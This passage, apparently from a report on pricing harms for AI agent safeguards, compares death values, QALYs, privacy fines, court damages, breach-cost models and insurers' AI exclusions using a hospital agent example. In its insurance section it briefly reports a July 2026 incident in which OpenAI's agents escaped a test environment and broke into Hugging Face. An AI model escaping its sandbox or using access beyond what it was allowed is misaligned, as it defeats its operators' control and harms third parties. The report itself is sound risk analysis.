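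Regulators avoid this within a country by applying an average. The department uses one nationwide value regardless of the income or age of the people at risk, and asks analysts to tell decision-makers separately when a measure particularly affects infants, disabled passengers or elderly people. In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that analysts supplement the totals with a breakdown of who gains and who loses.

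National averages still differ between countries. If one company's agent serves hospitals in both Ohio and Leeds and uses each country's official value, it will treat a death in Leeds as about a fifth as costly as one in Ohio. The case for letting the price vary is weak here, because the patients would bear the risk while the company saved the money. It is stronger when the people protected also pay for the protection, since an expensive safety rule can then force poorer people to buy more safety than they want. A company can use one value everywhere as a policy of equal treatment, but that value would no longer measure what each population is willing to pay.

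Consent is a harder problem, because a roofer who takes a dangerous job has agreed to the danger and gets extra pay for it, while the hospital's patients have not agreed to the risk or been paid to bear it. Economists can answer that the same is true of many people protected by road and pollution rules, and that the VSL is only meant to measure how much people want to avoid a risk. If someone is going to impose the risk anyway, counting it at $14.2 million per death protects the patients better than leaving it out.

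They can also choose a measure that fits imposed risks better. The patients start out without the added risk, so the measure should be how much they would demand to accept it, and people usually demand more to accept a risk than they would pay to remove one. US wage studies come closer to measuring this amount than European surveys do, which is a reason to prefer the American figure for agents. But the wage studies cover only people who took the job, so those who would have demanded more are missing from the data. Abelson also lists as unresolved whether the VSL should depend on who is responsible for a death. Even a perfect price would measure only the size of the harm and wouldn't settle whether the hospital may impose it without asking.

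### Harms with no accepted price

An agent can seriously harm a person without causing death or physical injury. It could cause weeks of distress, lead to a wrongful arrest, or treat people worse because of their race. The American and British schedules above include no price for these harms. Courts award damages for some of them, but the awards settle individual cases after the event and don't provide a standard rate for a small risk of the harm.

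Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are a partial solution to pricing deaths and injuries. One QALY is a year of life in perfect health, so two people who each gain a year at 50% quality gain one QALY between them. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025) explains that UK government departments value a QALY at £70,000 in 2020/21 prices, while NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, generally uses £20,000 to £30,000.

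QALYs can price distress that measurably lowers a person's quality of life. Suppose a hospital's agent wrongly tells a patient that a scan shows cancer, and two weeks pass before anyone corrects it. If the fear lowers the patient's quality of life by 0.2 on a scale where perfect health is 1, the loss is 0.2 × 2/52, or about 0.008 QALYs. That comes to about £540 at the government's value and £150 to £230 at NICE's. The 0.2 would have to come from a survey in which people rated such an experience.

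QALY prices are also hard to reconcile with the prices for deaths. Australia's official VSL corresponds to A$235,000 per year of life, assuming that a death takes away 40 years and that people discount future years at 3%. Under the same assumptions, NICE's upper value of £30,000 per QALY implies a price of about £690,000 for the death of a healthy person, less than a third of HSE's figure. An operator who priced deaths by one method and distress by the other would build that mismatch into the agent's choices. A consortium led by HSE has questioned how robust the British value of a life-year is, in research published by the UK government. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* proposes deriving the VSL, the value of a life-year and the value of a QALY from the same information about people's preferences over health and longevity.

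Another objection is that QALYs can disadvantage disabled and older people. The Regulatory Policy Committee notes that they can undervalue treatment for patients who will never return to perfect health. If a survey rates life with a particular disability at 0.6, each year of life lost by a patient with that disability counts as only 0.6 QALYs. An agent minimising lost QALYs would therefore choose to endanger that patient over a healthy person of the same age. Using a single VSL for everyone avoids this.

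QALYs don't measure most of the harm done by arrest and discrimination. If an agent matches a patient to somebody else's arrest warrant, QALYs can count the anxiety and any illness that follows, but not the loss of liberty from a night in a cell. If an agent gives later appointments to patients with foreign names, QALYs can count the effect of the delay on their health. They would record the same loss if the agent had delayed a random group of patients by as much, so they leave out whatever is wrong with the unequal treatment itself.

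The US Department of Transportation asks grant applicants to describe any benefit they can't price, link it to a specific result of the project and state its size and timing where possible. Its economists then consider that description alongside the totals, but an automatic gate that uses only the total leaves out this human review.

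## Pricing data harm from fines and damages

The hospital table also used a round number, $100, for each exposed record. Transport departments publish a price for a death, but privacy regulators publish no equivalent for a record. They do publish fine schedules, which are official, public and already in money, so an operator could copy a per-record price from one without commissioning a survey. Operators can also look at what courts award to people whose data has leaked.

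### How European regulators set a fine

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, sets two maximum fines. According to ISW Legal's *Article 83 — General conditions for imposing administrative fines*, the upper tier is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the lower tier is €10 million or 2%. ISW Legal puts failures of security and breach notification in the lower tier. But Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR* puts infringements of the law's basic principles in the upper tier, and one of those principles is that organisations must keep personal data secure. A regulator could therefore penalise the same leak under either tier, and the maximum fine is twice as high under the upper one.

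Below the maximum, Article 83 requires each fine to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and lists eleven factors for the regulator to weigh. Two concern the harm directly: the gravity of the infringement, including how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered, and the type of data. Most of the rest concern the organisation's conduct, such as whether it acted on purpose, what security it had, whether it had broken the rules before, how well it cooperated, and whether it reported the problem itself.

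The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, has tried to make their calculations more alike. The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) set out five steps:

1. Identify what the organisation did with the data, and decide whether it committed one infringement or several.
2. Choose a starting amount from the tier, the seriousness of the infringement and the organisation's turnover.
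3. Raise or lower the amount for aggravating and mitigating circumstances.
4. Check the result against the legal maximum.
5. Ask whether the fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjust it if not.

Suppose a company with a turnover of €500 million exposes 50,000 records, and the regulator treats this as a lower-tier infringement with a maximum fine of €10 million. If the regulator rates the seriousness as high, the guidelines set a starting amount of 20% to 100% of the maximum, which is €2 million to €10 million, or €40 to €200 per record. If it rates the seriousness as low, the starting amount is at most 10% of the maximum, or €20 per record. Steps 3 to 5 can then change this amount.

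The EDPB leaves the final amount of a fine to the regulator's discretion. CEDPO's *Summary of EDPB Draft Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines* (2022) repeats the board's warning that the method is not an automatic calculation. An operator who wants a per-record price from the GDPR must therefore either use the maximum fine, which few infringements would receive, or guess what a regulator would decide.

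### American schedules charge by the violation

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which covers health privacy, looks more like a price list, with a range of penalties for each violation and an annual ceiling on the total for violations of the same provision. The amounts below come from eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table*, except those in the last column, which come from Mercer's *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* (2026).

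| Fault | Minimum per violation | Maximum per violation | Published annual ceiling | Reduced annual ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not reasonably have known | $145 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $25,000 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,461 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $100,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $250,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $1,500,000 |

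The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the reduced ceilings in its *Notification of Enforcement Discretion Regarding HIPAA Civil Money Penalties* (2019) but, as Mercer notes, has never added them to the published table. The other amounts took effect in January 2026. They should still apply, because the White House budget office has since cancelled the 2026 inflation adjustments, according to Verisk's *The Office of Management and Budget Cancels CMPs Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

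Suppose HHS counts each patient as one violation and accepts that the hospital could not have known about the problem. 50,000 violations at $145 each would come to $7.25 million, but the published ceiling limits the penalty to about $2.19 million, or $44 per record. The reduced ceiling limits it to $25,000, or 50 cents per record. The hospital could pay more if it broke several provisions or the violation lasted into another year.

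The ceiling also means that, once it is reached, extra records add nothing to the total. At $145 per patient, the hospital reaches the published ceiling after about 15,100 patients and the reduced one after 172. A safeguard that copied this schedule exactly would put the same price on exposing 50,000 records as on exposing five million.

California's consumer privacy law has no such ceiling. *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025* (Cole and Ocampo, 2025) lists the current maximum as $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if the violation is intentional or involves a minor's data. The state will next adjust these amounts in January 2027. If each of 50,000 people counts as a violation, the maximum is $133 million, or $399 million at the higher rate. Actual fines have been much smaller. In September 2025, the state's privacy agency fined a company $1.35 million, its largest fine up to then,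 according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Privacy Protection Agency Levies Record $1.35 Million Fine*.

### Why a fine is a poor measure of harm

If two companies leak the same 50,000 records in the same way, the people in those records suffer the same harm, but the companies' maximum GDPR fines can differ. In the upper tier, a company with a turnover of €500 million faces a maximum of €20 million, or €400 per record. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €2 billion, or €40,000 per record. The law sets a higher maximum for the larger company because a €20 million fine would be 0.04% of its turnover and would hardly deter it.

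Turnover here can mean the turnover of a whole corporate group, because the GDPR uses competition law's concept of an "undertaking". If a group with a turnover of €50 billion bought the hospital, the maximum price of a patient's record would rise a hundredfold. A public hospital might face no fine, because the GDPR lets each country decide whether regulators can fine public bodies.

The price also depends on fault. Under HIPAA, the minimum penalty for uncorrected wilful neglect is about 500 times the minimum for a violation that nobody could have known about, even if the same record leaks to the same stranger. The penalty for wilful neglect also depends on whether the hospital corrects the problem within 30 days. A safeguard has to price the harm before the agent acts, when neither the degree of fault nor the speed of the correction is known.

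A fine set purely to deter would differ from the harm for yet another reason. HHS gives maintaining the deterrent effect of penalties as one purpose of its yearly increases, in HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). If regulators catch only some of the organisations that break the rules, a fine equal to the harm is too small to deter, because a company that compares costs will multiply it by the chance of paying. To make the expected fine equal the harm, a legislature would need

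fine = harm ÷ probability of enforcement.

If a leak does $5 million of harm and regulators act on one leak in ten, the fine should be $50 million. Using that fine as a measure of the harm would overstate the harm tenfold.

Actual fines can instead understate the harm. Suppose the hospital has a 5% chance of paying HIPAA's published ceiling of $2.19 million after a leak. Its expected fine is about $110,000, or $2.19 per record, which may be far less than the harm to patients. Figures on how often regulators fine companies for leaks would help, but they are hard to assemble. *CCPA Penalties and Fines*, by the compliance software vendor Clym, counts 14 settlements under the California law. This suggests that enforcement is rare, but it doesn't show what share of violations leads to a penalty.

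The expected fine is lower when a leak is harder to detect. If an operator uses it as the price, the safeguard would score a leak that nobody notices as less harmful than one that the hospital discovers and reports. Patients are usually worse off when nobody notices the leak, since they don't know to change their passwords or watch their accounts.

### What courts award for data harm

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people harmed by an infringement claim compensation from the organisation responsible, including for non-material damage, which is harm without financial loss, such as distress. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that claimants must show they suffered damage as well as an infringement, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Later that year, in a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, it accepted that people's fear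 of future misuse of their data can count as non-material damage.

In *juris* (2024), the Court of Justice held that national courts need not apply the Article 83 factors for fines when they set damages, because damages are meant to compensate and fines to punish. An operator that used a fine as the price of harm would therefore merge two amounts that EU law keeps separate.

In *Scalable Capital* (2024), the Court of Justice held that damage from a data breach is not by its nature less significant than a physical injury. That rules out a general discount for data harm, but the sums courts award for it are still small compared with official prices for injuries.

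In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice indicated that about €100 could be appropriate compensation for the loss of control over one's data alone. In that case, strangers had used Facebook's contact search to match phone numbers to profiles, and data on about 533 million users appeared online in 2021. The court held that losing control of one's data is itself damage, even if nobody misuses the data and the person feels no particular anxiety. At €100 each, 50,000 people would receive €5 million. If a euro is worth $1.15, about 370 such awards would equal the US Department of Transportation's price for one minor injury.

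The EU's General Court awarded four times as much, €400, in *Bindl v Commission*. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor* (2025) explains that a man living in Germany visited the website of an EU conference, where a "Sign in with Facebook" link led to the transfer of his IP address (the number identifying his internet connection) to Meta in the United States. The award was for being left in "a position of some uncertainty" about his data, according to Linklaters' *Bindl v Commission*, which warns that similar awards could encourage mass claims. Taylor Wessing's *Bindl v Commission* notes that the court mainly applied a separate regulation for EU institutions, so the case is an imperfect precedent for companies.

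These two amounts are hard to treat as measurements on one scale. The amount was €400 for a single IP address sent to one company, but only about €100 for a phone number linked to a name and published to the world. Neither case involved a medical record, so an operator who wanted to price a leaked diagnosis would have to guess how much higher to set the amount.

California law lets people sue if their unencrypted data leaks because a business failed to maintain reasonable security. Each person can recover a statutory amount between $107 and $799 per incident, or their actual losses if those are greater. For 50,000 people, the statutory total is between $5.35 million and $39.95 million. The law exempts most medical records held by hospitals, so these amounts fit a shop's customers better than a hospital's patients, but they show what a legislature considered reasonable when nobody can prove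 a loss.

These damages also reflect more than harm. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3286* (2024) lets a court choosing an amount within the range consider how wilful the misconduct was, how long it lasted, and the defendant's assets and net worth. The damages go to the people affected, while California's administrative fines go into a state fund. The state uses the fund to cover enforcement costs, then invests most of what remains and spends the rest on grants.

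The total paid in damages also depends on how many people claim. If only 5% of 50,000 patients claimed €100 each, the hospital would pay €250,000, or €5 per exposed record. That is the right figure for the hospital's own loss, but the other 95% of patients have lost control of their data too, so a price for harm has to apply the €100 award to all 50,000.

### The range of prices for 50,000 records

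The table below uses an exchange rate of $1.15 per euro and a value of $14.2 million per death. At these values, Plan A has the lowest expected total if an exposed record costs between about $0.28 and $563. Plan C is cheapest below that range, and Plan B is cheapest above it.

| Source of the price | 50,000 records | Per record | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, no knowledge, reduced ceiling | $25,000 | $0.50 | A |
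| HIPAA, published ceiling | $2.19 million | $44 | A |
| California damages, minimum | $5.35 million | $107 | A |
| German ruling on loss of control | $5.75 million | $115 | A |
| GDPR lower-tier maximum, €500 million turnover | $11.5 million | $230 | A |
| GDPR upper-tier maximum, €500 million turnover | $23 million | $460 | A |
| *Bindl* award | $23 million | $460 | A |
| California damages, maximum | $39.95 million | $799 | B |
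| California fine, maximum for an unintentional violation | $133 million | $2,663 | B |
| GDPR upper-tier maximum, €50 billion turnover | $2.3 billion | $46,000 | B |

The highest price is 92,000 times the lowest. Plan A is still the better choice at most of the prices, as it was with the range of values for a death. But a hospital that used the GDPR maximum would switch to Plan B if a €50 billion group bought the hospital, even though Plan B carries ten times Plan A's risk of killing a patient and nothing about the patients or their records would have changed.

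The damages fall within a much narrower range, from $107 to $799, so they are a better starting point for pricing the harm to patients. But that range still includes the point at which Plan B becomes cheaper than Plan A. The damages may also be similar partly by accident, since judges and legislators tend to pick round numbers of a similar size for intangible harms.

### The defence of fines as prices

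The best argument for using fines is that a legislature has the authority to decide what a stranger's privacy is worth, while an engineer who types $100 into a safeguard does not. A legislature can also take account of harms that no individual claimant would raise. For example, if patients come to expect leaks, some will hide symptoms from their doctors, but a court compensating one person for one leak has no reason to count that harm. Fines also give a hospital's managers a reason to keep the figure in the safeguard up to date, because the hospital may have to pay one if it leaks records.

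The argument from authority fits some of these figures better than others. In the GDPR, the legislature set maximum fines and a list of factors but left the sum in each case to regulators, so it never chose €400, or any other amount, as the price of a record. California's statutory damages come closer to a price set by a legislature, because the law states an amount per person per incident.

A fine is also a penalty rather than a price, so a hospital that pays one hasn't bought the right to leak records. The schedules therefore set higher amounts for deliberate conduct. California's maximum triples if a violation is intentional, and HIPAA's minimum is a hundred times higher for wilful neglect, even if the hospital corrects it in time, than for a violation that nobody could have known about. If a safeguard's log showed that the hospital had weighed a likely leak against the fine and let the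 agent proceed, a regulator could use it as evidence that the leak was deliberate, and the hospital might then owe the higher amount.

Firms pay fines, so an estimate of a firm's own losses should include them. The operator should multiply the fine it realistically expects by the chance of enforcement, then add damages and the response costs that breach studies report. To estimate the harm to patients, it should enter an amount for each person affected, whether or not anyone sues. The two estimates overlap because compensation moves part of the patients' loss to the hospital. If a patient suffers €100 of harm and the hospital pays €100 in compensation, counting both gives a total of €200 when only €100 of harm occurred.

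## Pricing data harm from insurance and breach losses

Insurers and breach researchers record how much money organisations lose when data leaks, including the costs of investigators, letters to customers and lawyers, as well as lost sales and any fine. These are actual losses, already in dollars. An operator could divide them by the number of records exposed to get a price per record, but losses vary so much between leaks that the result is rarely reliable.

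### How a loss model works

An insurer setting the price of a year's cover estimates how often losses happen and how large each one is. It keeps the two estimates apart because frequent small losses and a rare ruinous one can have the same average. A computer then simulates many possible years:

1. It draws the number of events in a year from a distribution fitted to past frequencies.
2. It draws a loss for each event from a distribution fitted to past losses.
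3. It adds up the year's losses.
4. It repeats these steps, perhaps 100,000 times, and sorts the totals by size.

The average of the simulated yearly totals is the expected annual loss. The 99th percentile is the total that only one simulated year in a hundred exceeds. FAIR also separates how often losses occur from how large they are.

The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) analyses publicly reported security incidents from 2008 to 2024. Its healthcare figures, which suit a hospital, put a typical organisation's chance of at least one incident in a year at 9.1%. The median loss in healthcare is $557,000, and one loss in twenty exceeds $14 million. If losses follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, those two amounts determine the distribution, and the mean loss is about $3.8 million. Assuming at most one incident a year,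 the model gives these results.

| Measure | Annual loss |
|---|---|
| Median year | $0 |
| Expected loss | $346,000 |
| Exceeded in 1 year in 20 | $437,000 |
| Exceeded in 1 year in 100 | $6.2 million |
| Exceeded in 1 year in 1,000 | $50 million |

Only about one year in 18 costs more than the expected loss, but some of those years cost many times more. The 9.1% is probably too high for a hospital with a clean record, because Cyentia calculated it only from organisations already in its incident database. It also covers the whole organisation and every kind of incident, including ransomware. An operator pricing one action would replace the 9.1% with the chance that the action causes a leak, such as the 1% in Plan A.

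### Why the average is a poor guide

Cyber losses are heavy-tailed: a few extreme events account for much of the total. The Cyentia Institute reports a median loss of $603,000 and a mean of $14 million across all industries. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found that the mean loss was about 160 times the median and exceeded at least 90% of losses. In its data, 5% of losses exceeded $10 million and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion.

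An average from such data depends heavily on luck. At a rate of 0.17%, a sample of 600 events would contain about one loss above $1 billion on average, and each such loss would add at least $1.7 million to the sample's mean. But about a third of samples that size would contain none. Two researchers could therefore use the same method correctly and publish very different averages.

More data may not solve the problem. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) cites a study by Maillart and Sornette of 956 incidents of personal data loss in the United States between 2000 and 2008. The study found that the chance of an incident exposing more than n records falls roughly in proportion to n^−0.7. Incidents ten times as large are only about five times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds about twice as much to the average as the step before. The average never settles because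 the distribution has an infinite mean. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about financial losses in most business sectors, and warns that this could make cyber risk uninsurable.

No real loss is infinite, since a company has only so many records to expose and so much money to lose. A lognormal distribution, which other researchers have fitted to breach data, also has a finite mean. But the mean is hard to estimate in practice because it depends on the size of the largest possible loss, and past data provides little information about that. An operator can reduce this difficulty by restricting the agent's access. If the hospital's agent can reach only 50,000 records, it can't cause a leak of 50 million, although the cost of leaking those 50,000 remains uncertain.

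### One price for every record

Breach researchers have often summarised losses as an average cost per record. According to Theriot and Gowan (2023), in *Does Decomposing Losses Improve Our Understanding of the Financial Impact*, the Ponemon Institute put this average at $150 about ten years earlier. Ponemon also does the research for IBM's annual breach study, probably the best-known source of such figures.

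IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) draws on 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) gives the sample and global average for 2026. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives that year's range of breach sizes, and Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the American and healthcare averages.

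| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 600 | 602 |
| Period of the breaches | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Records per breach | 2,960 to 113,620 | 2,590 to 115,380 |
| Global average cost | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| US average cost | $10.22 million | $11.5 million |
| Healthcare average cost | $7.42 million | $6.64 million |

Press reports give different figures for the global average cost of a data breach in 2026. Security Management gives it as $6 million and treats $4.99 million as the previous year's figure. IBM puts the 2026 average at $4.99 million and says $6 million is the average for breaches in which attackers used AI. The web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) confirms the $4.99 million average, but gives $6 million as the figure for model inversion, a narrower type of attack that extracts sensitive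 data from an AI model.

The 2025 report also gives average costs per record: $160 for customers' personal information, $168 for employees', $178 for intellectual property and $115 for anonymised customer data. IBM warns against using the overall cost per record to price breaches of millions of records, because the study leaves out very large breaches. It also says margins of error can't be calculated, because the sample wasn't chosen scientifically.

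A flat price per record is probably inaccurate, because a breach of twice as many records may not cost twice as much. Of the 2025 average breach cost, detection and escalation made up $1.47 million, lost business $1.38 million, the response after the breach $1.20 million and notification $0.39 million. Notification depends most directly on how many people the breach affects, but it accounts for only 9% of the total. A forensic team may have to do much the same work whether an intruder copied 5,000 records or 50,000.

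The Cyentia Institute's *Exaggeration per record* tested the flat price only on incidents within the size range of IBM's 2025 study. It found about a 74% chance that an estimate would be off by at least 100% and about a 37% chance that it would be off by at least 1,000%.

The two organisations may disagree partly because IBM includes indirect costs such as lost customers, while Cyentia's data mostly captures direct losses that appear in public records. But this doesn't explain why costs of a similar kind vary so much between breaches. Theriot and Gowan describe two leaks of health records that led to settlements. Quest Diagnostics paid $195,000 after a breach of 34,000 records, or about $6 per record. Aetna's costs came to $19 million for 12,000 records, or nearly $1,600 per record.

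### Fitting losses on logarithmic scales

A common alternative is to fit a line to the logarithm of the cost and the logarithm of the number of records:

ln(cost) = α + β × ln(records).

β is the percentage by which the cost rises when the number of records rises by 1%. The cost per record is constant if β is 1 and falls as breaches get larger if β is less than 1. *Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (2023) cites Jacobs's 2014 estimates of α = 7.68 and β = 0.76, which give the following costs.

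| Records exposed | Flat price of $160 | Jacobs's formula | Formula's cost per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $160,000 | $410,000 | $410 |
| 50,000 | $8 million | $8.1 million | $161 |
| 1 million | $160 million | $79 million | $79 |
| 10 million | $1.6 billion | $450 million | $45 |

The two methods happen to agree for a leak the size of the hospital's database, but the flat price is lower for small leaks and much higher for very large ones. If Jacobs's formula is right, an operator that priced all its agents' actions at a flat rate would worry too little about small leaks and too much about very large ones.

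The formula can also be far off. *Parametric insurance for extreme risks* compares it with two actual breaches. It predicts about $79 million for a breach of 1 million records that cost about $39 million, and $1.5 billion for a breach of 50 million records that cost $350 million. ISACA's *The True Cost of a Data Breach* reports that a logarithmic formula explains about 50% of the variation in cost, compared with 24% to 29% for straight-line formulas. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one type of formula is assessed on variation in dollars and the other on variation in logarithms, but on either measure the number of records leaves about half or more of the variation unexplained.

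Theriot and Gowan add other information about each breach, such as the firm's revenue, its industry and the type of data. They model three kinds of cost separately, using the 2,983 data breaches in a set of 17,796 cyber events. With 10% more records, a firm's initial response costs rise by 5%, its later costs from dealing with customers and lawsuits by 2.5%, and its fines and judgments by 2%. At those rates, doubling the number of records raises the three costs by about 43%, 20% and 15%. Breaches of health data are twice as likely to lead to a fine or judgment. Fines and judgments are 95% less likely in North America than in the European Union, but 2.75 times as large when they occur.

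Theriot and Gowan acknowledge that Shevchenko and colleagues, using the same database, found no clear link between losses and the number of records. They respond that the earlier study included every kind of cyber event, while theirs covers only breaches of personal data. This explanation is reasonable, because a ransomware attack can halt a factory without exposing any records.

A fitted line also needs correcting before an operator can use it to calculate expected loss. It predicts the typical loss for a breach of a given size, and in heavy-tailed data the average is higher. If losses are lognormally distributed around the line, the average is the predicted loss multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ measures the spread of the logarithms. For example, if σ were 1.5, the average would be about three times the prediction.

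It is therefore safer to report a range of possible losses. Help Net Security's *Over 60% of the Fortune 1000 had at least one public breach*, which covers an earlier Cyentia study, reports that a leak of 1,000 records has a 6% chance of costing more than $10 million. That chance alone adds at least $600,000 to the expected loss, almost four times the $160,000 total from a flat price per record.

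### The hospital's records at $160 each

If the hospital's agent exposes all 50,000 records, the loss at $160 each is $8 million. Plan A has a 1% chance of this, so its expected data loss is $80,000. Plan C has a 2% chance, so its expected data loss is $160,000. Both plans also have $20,000 in expected downtime or fees, and Plan A has $142 for the risk of a death, so the totals are about $100,000 for Plan A and $180,000 for Plan C. Plan B still costs about $301,000, so Plan A is the cheapest at $160 per record.

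The $160 figure is an average for customer information across 17 industries. In the same study, the average healthcare breach cost two-thirds more than the average breach overall, so a hospital might reasonably expect a higher price. However, differences in breach size could explain some of the gap.

If staff stop a leak after it exposes only 5,000 of the database's records, the flat price falls to $800,000, but Jacobs's formula gives $1.4 million. Ten separate leaks of 5,000 records would cost $14 million under the formula, compared with $8.1 million for one leak of 50,000. A safeguard that uses such a formula therefore needs a rule for when several exposures count as one leak, whereas a flat price gives the same total either way.

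### Whose loss the figures measure

Like FAIR's six forms of loss, IBM's four cost categories count only costs to the organisation. These include credit monitoring, help lines and discounts for the people affected, because the organisation pays for them. If a criminal uses a leaked record to take out a loan in a patient's name, and nobody traces the fraud back to the hospital, the total leaves out the patient's loss. A patient may also lose a job because an employer learns of a psychiatric diagnosis, and if the patient never makes a claim, the total leaves out that loss too.

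Breach losses can also overstate the harm to society. When a customer leaves a company after a leak and buys the same service elsewhere, IBM counts the company's lost revenue, but a competitor gains much of it. Lost business made up 31% of IBM's average breach cost in 2025. A hospital whose patients have nowhere else to go would lose less business than a shop, so its leak would appear to cost less, even though its patients may be harmed more.

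### How insurers treat losses from AI agents

Insurers' payments reflect the harm even less directly, because an insurer pays only what the policy covers. Many older policies never mentioned AI, so they could cover losses it caused because nothing excluded them. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* calls this silent coverage and describes how insurers are ending it.

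Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that major insurers were asking regulators to approve AI exclusions in policies covering company directors and professional errors. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for much of the American market, published three exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion from the insurer Berkley goes further and applies to any claim arising from the actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. National Law Review notes that very broad exclusions may be vulnerable in court, since judges interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer.

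It is harder to tell how many policies now contain these exclusions. In Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin says insurers are increasingly filing to use the ISO forms, but nobody will know how widely they apply them until policies come up for renewal. By November, Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, was reporting Erin Kenneally's claim that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally's company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she stands to benefit if they find the present situation unsatisfactory.

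Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found in August 2026 that most cyber insurers, by contrast, were clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than excluding it. Some have added explicit cover. But cyber policies usually require a security event, such as unauthorised access, and an agent can cause a loss while using access that its operator gave it. The hospital's agent has permission to read all 50,000 records, so if it sends them to the wrong place, the insurer could argue that no security event occurred.

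Cover can also depend on whether the policyholder is the victim or the operator. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) considers the attack of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A typical cyber policy would cover the victim's losses because it applies to unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. The operator's cyber policy would not automatically cover its liability to the victim. Its errors and omissions policy might, but generally only if somebody shows that the operator itself did something wrong.

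A few insurers sell dedicated AI cover. Reuters names Armilla AI, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL, whose products cover risks such as models that perform worse than expected, false outputs and intellectual property infringement. Insurers have few past claims to price these policies from. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes estimating losses from an agent's recorded behaviour, the setting it works in and its customers' exposure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that cover for agents could reach billions of dollars per enterprise by 2030 if insurers cooperate to make agents more insurable. It also argues that insurers probably cannot take their usual approach of starting with small policies and expanding as claims accumulate, because agents change too fast for the data to keep up.

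Losses are also harder to insure when many companies depend on the same few AI models. If 10,000 companies use one model and it develops the same fault everywhere, they incur losses at the same time, and an insurer can't rely on premiums from unaffected companies to cover the claims. Infosecurity Magazine cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon as saying that the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 correlated claims from an error by a single AI provider. Some insurers now exclude such events.

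Even a policy that covers AI may pay only a small part of a loss. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a policy with $5 million in cyber cover that caps AI claims at $500,000. Ignoring any deductible, that policy would pay $5 million for an $8 million leak of 50,000 records, but only $500,000 if the leak counted as an AI claim.

| Policy | Insurer pays | Per record |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million limit, AI covered in full | $5 million | $100 |
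| $5 million limit, $500,000 limit for AI | $500,000 | $10 |
| AI excluded | $0 | $0 |

The hospital and its patients suffer the same harm in every row. If the hospital's safeguard based its per-record price on insurance payments, a new exclusion at the next renewal would cut that price from $100 to nothing, and the agent could then expose any number of records without using up its cap.

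## The case for separate limits

Estimates so far of the cost of one exposed record range from 50 cents to $46,000, and an insurance policy that excludes AI would pay nothing for it. An operator can avoid choosing a dollar value for a record by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm in its own unit, such as the number of records exposed, the amount of money lost and the risk of death. An action must then stay within every limit.

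### Limits, vetoes and strict priority

People who reject a common price often confuse three different rules. Suppose an agent can do a task in four ways that expose different numbers of records and lose different amounts of money.

| Action | Records exposed | Money lost | Total at $100 per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 40 | $9,000 | $13,000 |
| X | 90 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Y | 110 | $0 | $11,000 |
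| Z | 39 | $1,000,000 | $1,003,900 |

Y ranks best on a money scale at $100 per record. With separate limits of 100 records and $10,000, Y fails because it exposes too many records, even though it loses no money. Z fails because it loses too much money. W and X both pass, but the limits don't rank them, so choosing between them requires another rule. Differences below a limit also don't count, so exposing 99 records is as acceptable as exposing one.

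Under a veto, failing any one limit blocks an action. Separate limits can also work without a veto. For example, a safeguard with five limits could allow an action that fails only one of them, or send it to a person.

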